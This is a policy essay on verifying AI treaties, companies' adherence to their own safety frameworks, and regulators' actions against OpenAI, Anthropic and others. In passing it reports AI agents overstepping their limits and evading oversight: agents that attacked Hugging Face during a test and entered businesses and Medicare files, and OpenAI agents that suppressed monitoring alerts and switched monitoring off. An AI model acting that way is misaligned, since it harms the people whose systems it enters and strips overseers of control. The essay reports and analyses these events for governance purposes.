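The most detailed proposal for checking an AI treaty is a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework the IAEA uses and interviewed 18 experts. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

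- The company produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, with their data and code, have the properties the rules require.
- Declared work accounts for all the computing done at known data centres.
- Nobody is running a hidden data centre, or a large hidden collection of chips.

A cheat would choose whichever of these was easiest to get around. Even excellent tests of declared models would achieve little if a company could train another model in a data centre that regulators didn't know about.

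Some of the evidence is physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a data centre's expected power use with its actual use. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips that need 1 kilowatt each, including cooling. If the meter reads 13 megawatts instead of 10, up to 3,000 chips may be undeclared. But with 100,000 chips and a 5 per cent margin of error, 5,000 undeclared chips could go unnoticed, which is enough for the kind of work the RAND proposal is meant to catch.

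Power use also reveals little about what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit how quickly chips can exchange data, because training a large model requires much more data exchange than running one. It would also send inspectors to data centres. These measures might stop a forbidden training run, but they would not prevent a company from giving an existing model too much freedom on the company's own systems, since running the model would be allowed.

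Baker and colleagues describe six methods. Any one of them could in principle be enough if fully developed, but some are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing | Suppliers could build in a back door |
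| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware | Cheats may find ways around the devices |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors check total use and repeat some declared work on trusted machines | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate computers | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
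| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report specified violations in confidence | Ready to set up | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, and already used elsewhere | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's AI work | Already in use in other fields | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

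Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the methods that rely on hardware until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Better hardware wouldn't reveal everything about a company. A network tap might confirm that a developer ran 1,000 hours of safety tests, but it couldn't show whether the testers looked for the right dangers or whether a manager ignored the results. Baker and colleagues mostly leave companies' general cybersecurity out of their proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors may easily confirm that a building is secure against chip theft, but may find it harder to confirm that the model weights are safe. A thief could copy the weights over a network without removing any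 hardware.

Staff may be the best source on these matters. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be good at revealing whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. Whistleblowers would be less useful if only three people knew about a violation and all three wanted to hide it.

### What international bodies can do now

No international body can inspect an AI company as the IAEA inspects a nuclear plant. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can study the risks and publish warnings. In September 2026, it called for stronger safeguards on AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The International AI Safety Report also advises governments. A network of national AI institutes, founded in 2024, shares testing methods, but its members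 depend on their governments or the companies for access. Even the EU, which has legal powers, had to wait for access to one American model.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also plan a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their companies report incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. Even then, neither government could check whether the other had left something out.

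Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump also spoke against global AI regulation at the summit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), which makes an inspectorate with American support unlikely for now.

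National governments currently write and enforce the rules for AI. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants governments to agree by 2027 on a framework that includes independent oversight and outside evaluation of frontier models, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of wider talks in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

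### Should an international body write rules for companies?

Supporters of international rules for AI companies often cite the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor, and perhaps inspect, individual companies and computing clusters. It notes that the first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and later became much more extensive. An AI agency could likewise begin with a few modest duties.

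Such an agency could make governments more willing to restrain their own companies. They hesitate when foreign rivals might overtake them, and shared rules would reduce that fear if everyone could see that the others were obeying. The agency would also give countries without frontier companies a say. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at a UN summit there that small states often can't influence rules that affect them. Barbados, for example, has no power to inspect an American laboratory whose AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank.

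An agency regulating AI would have to write rules about things it couldn't measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear safeguards work because they rest on measurable quantities, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. If the agency copied the IAEA's structure without solving this problem, it would have inspectors and reports but little basis for its conclusions. It might also give false assurance, as the annual inspections of Iraq did.

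International rules are slow to change as well. The IAEA's members took six years after the Gulf War to adopt the Additional Protocol, and countries could still decline to sign it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an AI agency would also depend on governments' consent. If the agency told companies exactly how to monitor their agents, the instructions could be out of date before all its members had approved them. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the spread of the technology is too hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

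An international body would probably do better to start with facts it can check, such as where the large data centres are, how many chips they hold and whether governments have reported serious incidents. It could also require companies to keep records and old versions of their models, since inspectors can't examine what a company has deleted. Starting small carries a risk, though. Kelley (2023), in a study of past disarmament inspections, warns that inspectors who give up rights in their mandate find them hard to recover. A new agency might do best with a short list of rights that it insists on using in full.

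National regulators could write the rules on how companies train, test and use their models, because they can question staff and impose fines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. It could check whether each country has a regulator with enough staff and legal power, much as the IAEA relies on countries to keep their own accounts of nuclear material. But a government might protect its leading company by telling its regulator not to look too closely, so the international body would need the right to visit some companies itself and compare its findings with the national regulator's reports.

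## How far AI companies keep their own published rules

Outsiders who can't inspect an AI company can still compare its promises with what it publishes. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done since.

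The companies had promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They had also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. The text gave no way to tell whether a company had done enough, and commitments such as "empowering trust and safety teams" could mean almost anything.

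Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers, model documentation and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, journalism and other researchers' findings, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents gave too little detail or the researchers found none.

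The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points.

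These scores don't show that eleven companies leave their weights unprotected. As Wang and colleagues point out, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Suppose one company keeps its weights on isolated machines that only four employees can reach, and publishes nothing about it. Another publishes a detailed page on its access controls but doesn't enforce them, so 400 people can copy the weights. The first company would get no points for security, and the second might get full marks.

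Some low scores also reflect badly drafted commitments. The White House asked some companies to protect model weights even though they mostly don't build models. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't cover a company's next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. By September, they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

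The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done about each one.

### What the safety frameworks have in common

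Companies have since made more specific promises in their safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
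| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 | None |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to evaluate models | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
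| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company had written down how it might change its framework, but a third had no conditions for halting development. The gap in the last row is also serious, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers give it poor tools or instructions.

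METR's counts don't measure how strict the promises are. xAI, for example, lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Microsoft prefers to describe its thresholds in words because this leaves it more flexibility.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, also judges quality. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to third-party audits, and OpenAI for strong external testing. It urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. A rating like this can account for vague wording, which a count can't, but it depends more on the raters' opinions of what a good company would do.

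Numbers make a promise easier to check. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose side she takes, has tracked. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

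Anyone could see this mismatch, because both the limit and the score were public. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed with a score of 49 per cent, but it still lied almost half the time.

Google's promise was harder to check. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this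 new model. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see which model Google's servers are running.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A large developer must review the framework that binds it under California's SB 53 at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A company that is about to break its framework can therefore change the framework instead of its conduct. Suppose a company promises four weeks of outside testing in its framework, but its managers want to release a model after one. They could first publish a new version that requires only "appropriate" testing.

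In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the strongest framework of its kind. In it, Anthropic promised to pause or add specified safeguards if a model reached specified abilities. Anthropic supported SB 53, but just before it took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which remained voluntary. In February 2026, version 3.0 of that policy dropped the central promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety conditions.

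Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

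Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously because German banks underestimated their risks under similar pressure. If finding a dangerous ability no longer forces Anthropic to stop, the company has less reason to play the ability down, but the finding is also less likely to change what the company does.

Kaplan argues that pausing alone would badly hurt a company and might not make the world much safer. This is a good reason to bind all the companies to the same conditions, which SB 53 doesn't do.

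The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that got in the way of profits. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Gallagher is more worried about the compliance framework, which is legally binding. She expects other companies to promise as little as they can in theirs if the company with the best reputation for safety does so.

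Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its voluntary policy within two months of SB 53 taking effect. One case can't establish that the law makes companies promise less. But keeping the voluntary policy separate didn't protect that promise, which weakens the argument Anthropic might make that having two documents lets it promise more where a lapse won't bring a fine.

Gallagher doesn't think audits alone would solve this problem. She would rather have someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, who together with Ramakrishnan has argued for regulating companies instead of models, thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't want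 to leave them to the companies either.

### One line in OpenAI's framework

The clearest dispute over whether a company broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI says it wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but treated it as "High" as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

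A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High ability in cybersecurity, these include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further conditions. These safeguards are meant to contain a model that works against OpenAI's intentions while employees are using it.

The risk column next to it does mention one. It describes models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

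The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken both SB 53 and its own framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

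The wording favours the critics, since the line about safeguards doesn't limit them to autonomous models. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework connects the danger these safeguards address with autonomy. Another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model with High abilities.

Even under OpenAI's reading, someone would still have to find out whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

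Outsiders had some evidence suggesting that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But these testers were cybersecurity experts who may have been guiding the model, and OpenAI's definition requires it to act without human direction.

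Another admission in the card supports part of the complaint. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only afterwards and so couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, so the disagreement was mostly about whether it had to meet that standard at all.

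California's attorney general enforces SB 53, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in 2026. That November, he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

People outside OpenAI couldn't settle the Codex dispute from the published documents. To find out what OpenAI had meant in 2025, they would have needed the drafts of the framework and the emails about them. They would also have needed to know what the Safety Advisory Group knew about the model's autonomy and how many employees were using the model, since the safeguards apply only to "large-scale" internal deployment. A court could order OpenAI to produce such records, but as Gallagher notes, no independent body can resolve a dispute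 like this before a model goes on sale.

### Disclosure and conduct

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

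OpenAI disputes these allegations. Even if a court accepted all of them, OpenAI's score of 83 per cent for the White House commitments could still be correct. Wang and colleagues measured what the company had published by the end of 2024, and a company can publish more than its rivals and still supervise its agents badly.

Public documents show when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and that xAI released a model that had scored above the company's published limit. Outsiders can't tell from them whether engineers followed a security policy on a given day, or whether a manager ignored a bad test result that the company never published.

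Critics who depend on these documents may also give companies a reason to publish less. The Midas Project had a strong case partly because OpenAI had admitted that its framework was ambiguous, that its monitoring had limits and that it had no robust test for autonomy. If OpenAI had left those passages out, it might have scored slightly lower on an outside index, but its critics would have had much less evidence. Later disclosures carry the same risk. In October 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The attorney general cited that report against the company in his lawsuit the following month.

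## Orders and investigations aimed at single AI companies

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is one of the few cases in which a government has acted against a particular AI company. The others include an Italian order that took ChatGPT offline for four weeks, conditions two American states attached to OpenAI's restructuring, and questions the European Commission sent to about 30 companies. In each case, what officials could achieve depended a good deal on what they knew when they acted and what the company needed from them.

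### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante complained that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and that nothing kept children from using it.

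The Garante needed no inside information for most of this. Its staff could read OpenAI's privacy notice and open an account. They didn't know what personal data OpenAI had used in training, but they could act without first finding out, because European data protection law requires a company to show that it has a legal basis for using such data.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded its Italian subscribers. In April, the Garante listed what the company had to do to resume the service. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the data instead.

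The order had the clearest effect on things the Garante could check by visiting a website. It did much less about models that OpenAI had already trained, and a child could still type in a false date of birth. The order also disrupted the work of Italian programmers, whose output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, according to the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky. Output then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around such blocks.

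In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered the company's appeal, and reportedly annulled it a year later. The emergency order had changed the product within a month, while the fine took 21 months and OpenAI might never have to pay it.

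In January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order restricted the service but didn't give the authority the information it had asked for. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to return to the Italian market, but a company that cares less about a market can decline to explain itself.

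### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a company has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The two officials protect charitable assets in their states, and OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Delay would have been expensive because part of an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

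The attorneys general had been examining the plans for about a year. In September 2025, they also wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had used its chatbot heavily, including a Californian teenager, and asked for information about its safety precautions. On 28 October, they announced that they wouldn't oppose the restructuring, subject to conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
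- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can observe its board meetings and receive its information on safety.
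- OpenAI must tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Officials could write these firm-level rules without knowing how to make a model safe. They decided who inside OpenAI should have the final say and left the technical questions to that committee, which has an insider's access. This makes sensible use of officials' limited knowledge, provided the committee is willing to overrule the company.

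The states can easily check some of the conditions, such as who sits on each board and whether OpenAI has changed its corporate documents. They will find it much harder to check whether directors ignored shareholders' interests, as required, when they approved a model, because people rarely write down an improper motive. The committee's work is also private. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality. If the committee never stops a release, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models were all safe enough or the committee was too timid.

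The attorneys general can demand records from a charity and go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. But their strongest threat was to oppose the restructuring, and once they had let it go ahead, they couldn't use that threat again.

The most specific power the conditions gave the committee was over releases, but the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. A committee that oversees safety practices could have questioned how OpenAI isolated its test systems, but only if it had known that the isolation was weak. After the attack, California's attorney general went to court instead. His lawsuit could lead to an order that directly covers OpenAI's testing practices, but the case is at an early stage.

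### American orders and a European test

A government can also stop a company from cooperating with another country's regulator. In October 2026, AFP reported in The New Indian Express that the EU had taken months to test Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, "following US export control orders". An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again.

By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe, so it doesn't seem to have refused outright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that month that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office got its full powers in August. But an EU law requiring Anthropic to hand over a model doesn't cancel an American order forbidding it to. The company would have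 to break one to obey the other, and most of its staff and computers are in the United States.

AFP gives neither the text of the American orders nor the information behind them, so its report can't show whether they addressed a real danger. It also doesn't mention the suspension of Fable 5, another Anthropic model, so it doesn't support blaming the orders for that. The general law allows a good deal of secrecy, because the US Commerce Department can require a licence from a single company by sending it a letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia received such a letter about its AI chips in August 2022, and the public learned of it because Nvidia had to inform its investors. A company that isn't publicly traded might have no such duty.

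There is a reasonable case for export controls on a model that is unusually good at hacking, since every additional copy or account gives thieves another chance to steal it. But a European evaluator may find a flaw that American testers missed. The US government could allow such tests and still control the model by letting European officials examine it on Anthropic's own computers. The EU would still depend on American permission, and the delay over Mythos shows that this dependence can last for months.

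### Europe's first questions

On 30 July 2026, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission was three days away from gaining the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it was already talking privately to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies would send more information and that officials would consider whether to follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express.

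They did so within a month, though accounts disagree about the date. The law-firm briefing on Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, and he also gives the title of the document. 29 August was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the briefing may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the letters.

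Companies had to answer these requests, although the title, "Simple request for information", has caused some confusion about this. A company can decline a simple request about an AI system, but these requests concerned models, and a provider has to answer any request about a model. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, and *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa, also reports that recipients had to respond.

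Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These figures are consistent with the total of more than 30 companies that the Commission announced on 1 September. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for questions about copyright and training data alone therefore seems too high. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

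The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. These were easy targets to identify, since anyone can see that a document is missing. The safety requests covered matters that outsiders can't see:

- how the company protects its models against physical, human and AI-related threats;
- whether it has used outside experts to test its models;
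- how it monitors a model once the model is on the market.

The AI Office sent the questions with guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. Virkkunen explained that advanced models had become harder to assess and evaluators needed great expertise and enough time. A company that receives such guidance learns what officials consider a good answer. This may improve the company's testing, but it may also help the company describe poor testing in the terms officials look for.

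### Why voluntary documents weren't enough

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their summer incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny doesn't specify what the documents lacked, but Virkkunen later indicated this fairly clearly.

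On 9 November, she told four journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the August questions and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, she added, and companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

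A voluntary document can be accurate and still incomplete, like a government's list of its nuclear material. Officials could read a careful report on an agent that broke into a French business and still not know whether the agent had broken into other businesses or whether the AI company had checked. If they ask for the total number of break-ins, the company has to give a number, and it can be fined if that number is false.

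A company compelled to answer questions still can't report an escape that its own monitoring missed, so the AI Office would need to ask how the company searched for incidents as well as how many it found. The office could also compare the answers with reports from the businesses whose systems the agents entered.

Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen's account puts them on Friday 6 November. Hers is the better date, because she spoke on the record three days afterwards, while Bloomberg relied on unnamed people a month later. By 6 November, almost four months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

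The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). KultureGeek is a small French technology site, so the exact date is uncertain, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg in early December that officials were assessing both replies. KultureGeek also reports that the Commission asked the companies how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. This may be the most useful question, because the answer should show what each company thinks it got wrong.

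The Commission reportedly planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Opening them would not mean it had found that either company broke the law. The Commission has not fined anyone or ordered any change to a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules were working because they had already made companies hand over information, but he declined to give details. Officials know more than they did in July, but the public has no way to judge whether they know enough to prevent another escape.

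### Who reads the answers

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in late July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In June, Virkkunen gave Parliament similar figures and said most of the safety unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But in October, AFP put the total at around 125. No source explains the difference. Some staff may have left, or the two counts may differ in whether they include temporary workers.

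About 10 companies face the safety questions, so 38 people is fewer than four per company. Those people also have other work, such as advising on tests and dealing with whistleblowers. The American office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit had 45 people for one manufacturer, and it still missed the danger in the 737 MAX's software.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of the 160 recommended in the Pour Demain report that Christoph cites.

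Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The decision to send safety questions to only about 10 companies fits her advice. She also warned against neglecting dangers such as biological weapons just because they hadn't yet caused a visible incident. A small team may find it difficult to give those dangers enough attention while it spends the autumn reading about escaped agents.

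Outside experts provide some extra help. The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve their successors, according to the European Commission. Its members told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in more powerful models while their security and safety practices remained inadequate, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their intended goals. But most of the panel's members have full-time jobs at universities and research organisations, so they can advise officials on what to worry about but can't read every log.

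The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models without relying only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Testing models there won't show the Commission how companies run their own tests, where the summer's incidents began.

Even with more staff, the Commission might be unwilling to act on what they find. President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and operational independence as well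 as technical staff. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank hesitated despite having plenty of information, partly because they doubted that policymakers would support them.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on when in June the access happened.

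That is long compared with deadlines elsewhere. Europe's Code of Practice allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and California's law allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. These deadlines show roughly what legislators consider prompt, though neither text was written to protect an Australian agency and it isn't clear that either would cover this case.

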